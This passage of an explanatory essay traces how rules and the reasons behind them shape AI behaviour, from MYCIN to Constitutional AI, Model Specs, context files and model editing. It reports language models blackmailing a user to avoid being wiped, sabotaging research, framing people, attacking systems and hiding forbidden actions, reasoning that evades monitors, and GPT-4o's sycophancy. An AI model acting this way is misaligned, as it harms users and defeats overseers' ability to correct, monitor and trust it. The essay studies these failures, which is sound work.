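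Fel and colleagues automated part of the reasoning too. They trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs from 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with the condition had a chest drain and no other patient did. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, examined features learned by a medical imaging model and scored how likely each was to be a false cue. The researchers then penalised the features with the highest scores. With ordinary training, the classifier was right 33.3% of the time on its worst combination of condition and drain. When the agent's scores determined which features to penalise, accuracy on the worst combination matched or exceeded the 56.0% achieved by training on balanced data.

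This is an improvement, but 56% is only slightly better than a coin toss, and each combination had just 25 test patients. The researchers also chose their settings using another 100 patients, including some with a collapsed lung but no drain and some with a drain but no collapsed lung. A hospital with only the misleading data couldn't have chosen its settings this way.

Using an agent saves the work of marking X-rays, but somebody still has to check its judgement. For example, it scored text at the top of the image, including the word "portable", 9 out of 10 as a false cue. The word may still carry information about how ill the patient is, as with the portable scans at Mount Sinai, even though it isn't evidence of a collapsed lung.

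## Do language models generalise better when taught the reasons behind rules?

Explanation supervision mostly concerns which features a network should use. Developers of language models also want to correct behaviour such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown, but they can't list every situation in which it might occur. They hope that teaching a model the reasons for a rule will help it behave well in cases the rule doesn't mention. Clancey's study of MYCIN, whose rules left out their reasons, is a good place to start.

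### The rule about tetracycline

One of MYCIN's simplest rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* gives the missing reason: the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Someone who knows this can handle cases that the rule gets wrong. The last patient below is Clancey's example, and the third is invented.

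| Patient | What follows from the rule | What follows from the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Tetracycline is allowed | Tetracycline is allowed |
| Child of six, mild infection, other drugs available | No tetracycline | No tetracycline |
| Child of six, offered a new drug that also blackens teeth | Nothing, as the rule covers only tetracycline | Avoid the new drug |
| Child of six who may die without tetracycline | No tetracycline | Give tetracycline |

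A reason can extend a rule to new cases, and it can also show when to break the rule. Clancey was mainly interested in the second use. For example, doctors avoid giving children tetracycline because it can blacken their teeth, but a doctor may have to accept that harm if the infection could kill the child.

A reason also helps people check a rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled the age limit as seven. Nobody can tell from the rule alone whether seven or eight is right, but someone who knows the reason can look up when children's permanent teeth stop developing.

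Reasons are less important in ordinary cases. Doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, and some of the explanations they used were false. Medical students learned to associate low sugar in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the sugar. This explanation, which biologists had discredited, still helped students remember a correct rule, but it would be a poor guide to the rule's exceptions.

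### What NEOMYCIN changed

While building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules, Clancey found that the program could show students a rule but had no information about why the rule was true or why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order.

Some of that information was hidden in the way people had written the rules. For example, MYCIN's rule linking alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis first checked that the patient was over 17. The rule's author assumed that children aren't alcoholics and added the check to avoid a pointless question, although age isn't part of the medical argument.

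Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept the medical rules separate from the strategy for using them. One strategy rule was to pursue any unusual causes of the disease the program was considering. For bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the causes listed as unusual and investigated each in turn. The same rule would work for any other disease with such a list. Separating the strategy from the medical rules took many hours of discussion with the people who had written the original rules.

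However, NEOMYCIN couldn't reason about why its medical rules were true. Clancey compared it with five other systems and found that they couldn't either. NEOMYCIN could explain why it investigated one disease before another, but it couldn't have worked out when to give a child tetracycline.

Clancey wrote a program that printed reasons for MYCIN's 40 rules about bacterial meningitis. The reason it printed for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more vulnerable to infection. This explanation is sensible, but MYCIN didn't use it to reach a diagnosis, so the diagnosis would have been the same if the printed reason had been nonsense.

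### How written principles enter a model's training

A language model can process a reason written in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate it into rules first. Developers still need a way to make the reason affect the model's behaviour when it is no longer in the prompt.

Anthropic introduced one method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People wrote a short list of principles. A model answered a request likely to draw a harmful answer, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model judged which of two answers fitted a principle better. The researchers used these judgements in place of human ones about harm in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. The principles affected the model's weights only through the rewritten answers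 and the judgements.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, also trained the model on the reasoning. The researchers gave a model a safety policy and a request, and it worked out which parts of the policy applied before answering. Another model, which could also see the policy, filtered out poor results. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompt and fine-tuned the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, again using a judge that could see the policy.

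Both methods have newer versions. Anthropic's list of principles has become a long document, also called a constitution, that describes how its model Claude should think and behave. Anthropic now uses this document in training in several ways and has published experiments comparing some of them.

### Teaching Claude by example and by explanation

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email finds out that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models tried to blackmail Kyle.

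Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to find out what kind of training would prevent this. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, in which a model could commit blackmail, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These models are now old, but both had finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have learned about it during that training.

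The researchers traced the problem mainly to a gap in Claude 4's training. Nearly all the examples of good behaviour were chats, while in the tests the model could use tools such as email. They think the model, in this unfamiliar setting, fell back on patterns from its initial training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In the sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

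They first tried training on cases that resembled the tests. They had Claude generate thousands of scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept only transcripts in which the assistant didn't use those means. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

They then produced a second set of responses to the same kind of scenario, giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty. The researchers deleted these instructions before training. In both sets the assistant always resisted temptation, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on the second set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

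The last set was quite different because the user, not the assistant, faced a dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. In one conversation, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible. Sizes in the table are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

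| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour and more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

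Training on the advice conversations achieved the same result as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also generalised better to other situations. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on test-like sets of either size.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included cases like the tests, hardly ever used blackmail. But in situations very unlike those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This resembles the pneumonia detector's fall in accuracy on X-rays from Indiana. The two models differ in other ways too, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the experiments do.

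### Did the reasons make the difference?

The 15% and 3% results are the most comparable, since the scenarios were similar and the assistant resisted temptation in both sets. But the extra instructions changed the assistant's behaviour as well as its explanations. For example, in a response written with the instructions, the assistant plans to document an unfair decision and object through proper channels, while in one written without them, another assistant refuses to sabotage a rival but dwells on the rival's faults. The second set may therefore have worked better partly because the assistant in it behaved better.

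Before training on the advice conversations, the researchers had Claude compare each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training, so advice about ethical dilemmas wasn't enough by itself. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both.

More varied training exercises also helped, even without added reasons. In a separate experiment, the researchers took ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests, made the background instructions more varied, and added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request. Performance on the three tests improved faster than with the original exercises. The gain was small, but it supports the researchers' view that variety in training is important too.

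Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both seems to work best. Their results support this, but the experiments compared explanations with demonstrations, not with bare rules. To find out what reasons add to rules, someone would have to train one model on the constitution and another on the same text with the reasons removed.

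The three tests also cover only one of the two uses of a reason, which is to extend good behaviour to a new setting, as with the new drug that blackens teeth. A model can pass by doing this alone, because the rule against blackmail and the reasons behind it lead to the same action. None of the tests resembles the case of the dying child, where a model would have to recognise that a normally sound rule should not be followed.

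### Documents about the constitution

The researchers also tried training on documents instead of conversations. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, and the researchers trained a model on them before it learned to chat. They added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. These stories could describe a character's reasons as well as its actions.

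With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, which average three tests and come from experiments that started with a finished model.) The constitution doesn't mention the blackmail scenario, and the stories weren't specifically about blackmail, so the model wasn't just copying an answer. The benefit also lasted through later reinforcement learning in experiments with a smaller model.

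Training on documents taught the contents of the constitution better than training on chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents, while chats mostly teach it how to use that knowledge.

A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. The researchers think these models learned more than recitation, because those that recalled the document better also tended to do better on open-ended questions and the blackmail test. That is encouraging, but the models had trained on different amounts of text, so more training could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

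Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The training may therefore have taught the model partly about a character called Claude, and the model may not always act on that character's values. This would be a hidden condition like those in XCON's rules, except that nobody wrote it or can delete it.

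Adding about 12,000 of the stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of them showed characters setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, but the researchers don't know whether these psychological skills mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked.

People wrote only the constitution and the instructions for generating the training data, and Claude wrote the rest. For the advice conversations, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that misbehaved in 22% of cases. People didn't have to explain each example by hand, but the correction depends on how well a faulty model can interpret the constitution meant to correct it.

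### A less hopeful assessment

Anthropic's more recent experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is partly consistent with the earlier experiments, in which training on test-like cases also generalised poorly. But the advice conversations and constitution documents were meant to shape Claude's character, and they did affect its behaviour in quite different situations. The two accounts agree that such training can carry over, but differ on how reliably it does.

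Kutasov and colleagues measured specific effects, while Lindsey gives a general judgement. However, Lindsey was writing seven months later, with experience of much more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues had applied their methods to every released Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and seen improvements, but acknowledged having no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Lindsey's assessment probably deserves more weight for current models.

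Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Good results on the blackmail test therefore did not rule out serious misbehaviour elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues had warned. Teaching reasons may still have helped, since the models might have behaved worse without it.

Both accounts come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their results may depend on details of the company's training, and that other developers' models may respond differently.

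### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI has also moved towards broader principles. Its Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update explains existing principles more clearly and drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

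In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. They can then use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. This is the same argument as for the new drug that blackens teeth. It is a good argument for adding principles, but it doesn't show that detailed guidance does any harm.

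Clancey had found that making a rule more detailed can do harm. One of NEOMYCIN's strategy rules was to ask general questions before specific ones. A programmer could replace it with the exact conditions in which this is sensible, such as being in a hurry when the specific finding is rare. But the program would then need data on how rare each finding is and whether anyone is in a hurry, and it would no longer use the rule in other situations where it might help. A long specification may also contain more instructions than a model can follow at once.

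Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions from before and after the reorganisation and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions hadn't changed, and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users was basically the same. Mowshowitz considers the Spec a set of rules for action, in contrast to the Claude constitution, which emphasises character. The discarded "style" guidance included sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz reasonably objects that these are not matters of style.

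The Spec also limits what a model may do with a reason. It warns models against following instructions too literally, but also against privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but should leave the decision to them. An earlier document, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, similarly lets a model use the company's mission of benefiting humanity to interpret an ambiguous rule, but not pursue the mission independently or use it to decide which instructions to obey.

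Under this approach, a model advising on the dying child would explain that the infection is more dangerous than black teeth, and a doctor would decide whether to break the rule. This restriction gives up some of what Clancey valued in a human expert, but it seems sensible while developers can't be sure which reasons a model is acting on.

Changing the Spec also doesn't immediately change the models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, OpenAI said that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods. A new production rule in MYCIN took effect the next time the program ran, but maintaining a behaviour specification includes retraining the model and checking what it has learned. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on writing these documents, so they offer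 some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* and list eight open problems.

### A reason in a proof and a reason in a paragraph

Explanation-based learning and language models have almost opposite difficulties with reasons. An explanation-based learner can use a reason only if it fits into a proof, which is why the stacking program could not use the fact that a table was made of oak. But anyone could inspect the proof, and the program used every step in it, including any that were wrong.

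A language model accepts any reason that someone can write down. Suppose each training example contains a situation, a reason and then an action. Standard training on text gives this loss for the reason and the action:

loss = −log p(reason | situation) − log p(action | situation, reason)

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the reason, and the second falls as it becomes more likely to choose the right action after writing it. But if the right action is always to refuse, the model can reduce the second term to zero by always refusing, regardless of the reason. It would then write good explanations that had no effect on what it did, much like Clancey's program for explaining MYCIN's rules.

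The advice conversations are good evidence that training can teach a model more than a fixed habit. The assistant only gave advice in them, so the model couldn't have learned a fixed habit of refusing to commit blackmail. Something more general must have carried over from advising people to acting. But Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work, and the model might have learned to be cautious in general instead of learning the particular reasons in the text.

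An explanation that fits a model's action didn't necessarily cause it. In the blackmail test, models that misbehaved often gave reasons too. One noted that using the affair could count as blackmail, then went ahead, explaining that its main goal was to serve American interests and that it couldn't do that after being wiped. After training on advice, a model considered five options and chose to accept the shutdown. Both explanations fit the actions that followed.

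Deliberative alignment at least lets people read the model's reasoning, but that may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working more on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

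Better examples might also help. If a model trains only on cases of adults and of children with mild infections, it can get every answer right from the patient's age alone. It needs the reason about teeth only if the examples include a child who needs tetracycline to survive, or another drug with the same side effect. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the updated Model Spec is that many of its examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. Such examples would also make it hard to tell which reason a model had learned.

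## Do corrections to a language model interfere as they accumulate?

People keep correcting language models after they start using them, and they do this in three ways. They put many corrections in the prompt or in a context file, which holds standing instructions that the model reads before each task. They make others by editing the model's weights directly, with each edit intended to change one fact or behaviour. A company that trains models can also fine-tune them further, by adding examples or changing how the training scores answers. With all three methods, a correction that works well alone may fail, or spoil an earlier one, as corrections accumulate.

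### How many instructions can a model follow?

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words, each counted as one instruction. With all 500, even the best models included only 68%. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes three patterns in these results. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, followed nearly every instruction up to a certain number and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o declined fastest at the start. Most errors were omissions, and with 150–200 instructions the models were noticeably more likely to omit those near the end of the list.

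Models have improved a great deal since then. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeats the test with newer models, which still included every word when there were 500. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, needed lists of thousands of words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half the words when given 2,000. With 5,000, Claude Opus 4.7 omitted about half, while GPT-5.5 included 99%. Some failures were new. With very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

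But including a word is an easy instruction, because the model has to do it only once, anywhere in the text, and one word rarely interferes with another. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested harder instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. A response passed only if it met every requirement. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed less than half the time once there were seven requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

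Scoring explains part of the difference between thousands and seven. If a model follows each of n instructions with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. A model that is 99% reliable on each instruction follows all of 10 instructions about 90% of the time, but all of 500 less than 1% of the time. If success means following every instruction, GPT-5.5's 99% on 5,000 words is a failure, because about 50 words are missing.

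Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, every response from every model broke at least one rule, whether the rules appeared as a list, a table or ordinary prose.

### Do the instructions get in each other's way?

Vasileva's results suggest that they do, but only in a general way. Each added requirement reduced the average success rate on individual requirements to 92.2% of its previous level. The rate started at 72% for one requirement, so for eight it was

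72% × 0.922⁷ ≈ 41%

However, failures on different requirements were nearly independent. Hardly any pairs of requirements caused trouble specifically when they appeared together, so separating or rearranging them wouldn't solve the problem. Asking the model to plan first didn't help either, and with five attempts it met only one or two more requirements.

This finding has an important limit because Vasileva removed impossible combinations before the test. The program that checked for them rejected about 32% of the random sets of four requirements and 98% of the sets of twelve. Real corrections probably clash less often, since many of these requirements constrained the same few things, such as the number of words. But people who add a rule to a context file usually have no program to check it against the others. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at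 Scale*, found that tension and conflict between instructions were an important cause of the decline. Both findings could be right if clashes matter mainly in sets of instructions that nobody has checked.

A model that drops an instruction gives no error message. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested a possible fix in which a model rewrites the whole collection of instructions once, merging duplicates and adding a note wherever two rules conflict. In its tests, the rewrite helped weak models a lot but made little difference to strong ones or made them worse.

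Corrections given during a conversation also lose effect as it continues. Kutomanov cites a 2026 test of 50-turn conversations in which compliance fell by more than 11% with a single requirement and by more than 38% with several at once. Replacing a requirement halfway through restored compliance, but it then declined faster.

### Files that mostly grow

The best records of accumulating corrections come from coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code. Programmers give them context files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files. Depending on the agent, 59% to 67% of the files had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes), typically with one to three days between changes. Of the 100 later commits the researchers read, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and only 19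 deleted any.

Not all files change often, though. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that only ten files, 6% of those it studied, had at least ten commits.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey in which developers said they changed rules mainly to correct an agent's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. The same researchers checked 160 rule changes and found that the code followed the rules more often afterwards. So single corrections seem to work, at least for a while.

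Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The average file more than tripled in length, and the median file ended up with 39 instructions. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost when someone removed at least three-quarters of a file at once. The files then grew again, faster than before.

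Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there. People were less likely to delete older instructions, the opposite of what would happen if they removed instructions as they went out of date. It is also very hard to find out by experiment whether an instruction is still needed. Two instructions may prevent the same error, so each looks unnecessary until someone deletes both. Testing every subset of 39 instructions would take about 550 billion tests. If the file records the reason for an instruction, a maintainer only has to check whether that reason still applies.

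To test this, Chakrabarti had a language model maintain prompts for tasks with hidden requirements. The model saw only vague descriptions of the requirements that the answers had failed. In one condition, it could record its reason for adding each instruction in an attached comment. After 51 rounds, the prompts without comments were about three times as long as necessary, while those with comments were only 1.4% too long. Both kinds satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements.

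The comments therefore made the prompts easier to maintain without making them work better. The model that carried out the tasks never saw the comments, so this benefit differs from the one Kutasov and colleagues sought when they trained Claude on reasons. It is closer to the help XCON's maintainers lacked when they couldn't tell what a rule was for. In a small test on real projects, though, using comments to shorten the context files improved instruction-following by 17.7%.

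Hardly anyone records such reasons. Chakrabarti found them for only 0.9% of instructions. Ghimire and Damian cite a census in which 74% of instructions had no reason attached, so about a quarter did. The two studies probably counted different things. For example, "use this library because it is faster" includes a reason for the instruction but not the mistake that led someone to write it.

Context files can also be wrong from the start. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Many of these rules describe how a team would like its code to look, so an agent gets conflicting guidance from the rule and the code around it. People did better at keeping statements about where code is located up to date. When code moved, they corrected 61%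 of the outdated statements, most of them in the same commit.

Fixing one failure sometimes causes another. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer lists 118 failures by coding agents, nearly all from a six-week period. Earlier fixes had caused one group of these failures. One such fix was a program that updated files in the background to stop agents from working on old copies.

### Higher costs, similar results

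In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files help agents complete programming tasks. They ran four agents, with and without the files, on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written context files. These files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Files written by a language model lowered it slightly. Context files increased the cost of a task by over 20% on average, because the agents explored and tested more. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, a developer's file raised the cost from $1.15 to $1.30.

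In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) reached a similar result with two agents and 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit, but Khatri also looked at why agents had narrowly failed. In one case, an agent built everything the task required but introduced a bug that no fact in a context file would have prevented.

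In the one exception, a project's file included a warning that its full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 23% sooner. The warning is a good example of a useful correction because it contains information the agent couldn't easily learn from the code. But the result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the main analysis.

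Both studies judged an agent by whether its code passed tests, so they don't show that corrections in context files are useless. Many instructions concern things that tests don't check, such as which library a team prefers, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed the instructions well. A team may be paying more to get what it asked for, even though the code works no more or less often.

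### When a summary erases the corrections

Having a language model rewrite a long context file can leave an agent less accurate than it would be with no notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe an agent that worked through tasks in simulated apps such as email. After each task, a model rewrote the agent's accumulated notes. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any notes. The researchers call this context collapse.

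Their remedy is to keep the notes as a list of separate items and never rewrite the whole file. Each item has its own identifier and a count of how often it has been helpful or harmful. One model attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it. A second model draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into a few new items. An ordinary program then adds these to the list, so the model can't summarise the old ones. Another step removes items that mean nearly the same as others. This raised performance on agent tasks by an average of 10.6% over the methods the researchers compared it with.

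The counts do roughly the same job as PRODIGY's utility estimates, and like them may overrate two items that warn against the same mistake.

Items in a single list can also apply too widely. *RIZZ* (2026) points out that a rule that helps with one kind of task may harm another. Its method keeps separate notes for each kind of task, and moves a rule into the general notes only when evidence from several kinds supports it. This limits where each correction applies, though more loosely than ripple-down rules do.

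### Writing a fact into the weights

Model edits avoid the problem of long prompts, because the correction becomes part of the network. The best-known methods are ROME, from 2022, and its successor MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers. Both edit facts that have a subject, a relation and an object, for example to make a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

ROME treats one matrix of weights in the middle of the network, W, as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", its earlier layers produce a list of numbers, k, which acts as a key. Multiplying W by k gives a value, and the later layers use that value to work out the answer. The editor first finds a value v that would make the model answer "Rome". It then changes W so that the key k produces v. In its simplest form, the change is

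W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying this by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. But the change also affects other subjects. The value for a subject with key j moves by (v − Wk) times kᵀj / kᵀk, which measures how much the two keys overlap. If the overlap is 0.1, that value moves a tenth as far as the edited subject's value. ROME's refined formula disturbs common keys less, but keys still overlap.

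A movement of that size will usually do no harm. But after 1,000 edits of similar size in unrelated directions, the movements would add up to about √1,000 × 0.1, or roughly three times the size of one edit. Facts edited earlier are also at risk, because every later edit moves their values a little.

The formula also leaves out the consequences of the new fact. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would not be beside the Seine, but the procedure does not infer this. A model edit, much like a label, stores an answer and cannot include the reason for it.

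### From one edit to ten thousand

Early results were about as bad as this arithmetic suggests. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a few edits could make a model collapse if they involved particularly difficult facts. Most edits were safer. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that with most methods, Llama 2 kept its general abilities through up to about 20 edits. A few methods allowed hundreds or thousands.

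Edits also began to fail as they accumulated. In *O-Edit* (2024), the editing methods ROME and MEMIT still worked after 200 edits but declined rapidly beyond 500. After 1,500 edits to Mistral 7B, MEMIT's success score was only about 0.20 out of 1, and the model had lost both earlier edits and unrelated facts.

Later edits did more damage than earlier ones. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) traces this to the condition number of the edited matrix, which measures how much a small disturbance can affect the results of calculations with that matrix. This number rose as edits accumulated, so each new edit disturbed the model more. Larger models also lost more of their general abilities than smaller ones after the same number of edits.

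An editing method may also assume an unedited model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that one method, MEND, was completely unusable for a series of edits because it calculated every change for the original weights. The other methods failed less severely, generalising less well than their success on the edited facts suggested.

More recent methods have largely prevented the general damage. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) made 4,000 edits in a row to two models with seven and eight billion parameters. Earlier methods deteriorated badly, while a new one preserved the models' general abilities. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested up to 10,000 edits. Methods that accounted for earlier edits still declined after several thousand, but methods designed to match the result of making all the edits in one batch preserved the model's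 language understanding throughout.

It therefore seems that much of the interference came from making each edit without sufficiently accounting for the others, and that better mathematics can avoid it. But the tests of general ability covered tasks such as judging grammar and answering general-knowledge questions, and the edits were short factual statements. "The evidence for pneumonia is in the lungs, whatever the hospital" isn't a fact with one subject and one object, so we can infer little from these results about corrections of that kind.

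### Changes that looked good separately

Further training can change broader behaviour than a model edit can, and its side effects can be equally broad. The clearest documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

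OpenAI normally tests many small changes to its training separately, combines the good ones, and then evaluates the combined model. One update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

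Suppose, as a simplified example, that the main signal scores a frank answer three points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer two points above the frank one. The frank answer still scores a point higher overall if either new signal is added alone, but a point lower if both are. A developer who tested the two changes separately would see no problem with either. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights of its reward signals, and not all the changes were reward signals, so this example illustrates the kind of failure and not its exact cause.

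Testing changes separately doesn't explain why the update was released, however, because OpenAI also tested the combined model:

| Test | Result before release |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and were more concerned about tone and style |
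| An evaluation of sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

The user trial was a particularly poor check because people often like agreeable answers, so it had the same bias as the new reward signal. The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, but OpenAI decided to trust the figures.

OpenAI's Model Spec already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out in Fortune (2025). But none of the tests that decided the release measured whether the model followed it. OpenAI has since committed to adding such a test and to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

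The repair also shows how correcting a model through its prompt differs from correcting it through training. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Nobody could remove just the faulty part of the training, the way a MYCIN programmer could delete one rule, so restoring the old model also undid any improvements from the other changes.

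### Testing again when the model changes

Most people who write instructions for a language model don't control the model. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, warned that companies often updated their models without notice, which could stop a prompt from working. In their case study on detecting abusive comments, an update could cause regressions even when the prompt hadn't changed. Ordinary software tests aren't well suited to finding these regressions, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and more than one answer may be correct.

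Even when a model version doesn't change, companies retire it within 12 to 18 months of its general release, and users have to check every prompt again on its replacement, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). A newer model may follow an instruction more strictly or interpret a vague phrase differently. Arize could include three of the original models in its 2026 test only because it ran the test a month before their retirement.

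XCON's maintainers changed about half its rules each year, but a company with hundreds of prompts may have to recheck all of them when its model changes, even if its business hasn't. Some corrections will also be unnecessary, because they made up for a weakness that the new model doesn't have. It is hard to tell which ones without a record of why someone added them. Model edits have to be redone from scratch, since each changed a particular matrix in the old network.

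*RETAIN* (2024) calls this work LLM migration and offers a tool for finding regressions. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio does it. Tursio runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats this until every test passes. It then runs its current workload, and if anything fails, it adds new tests and starts again. Its first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure reduced the time to a couple of weeks.

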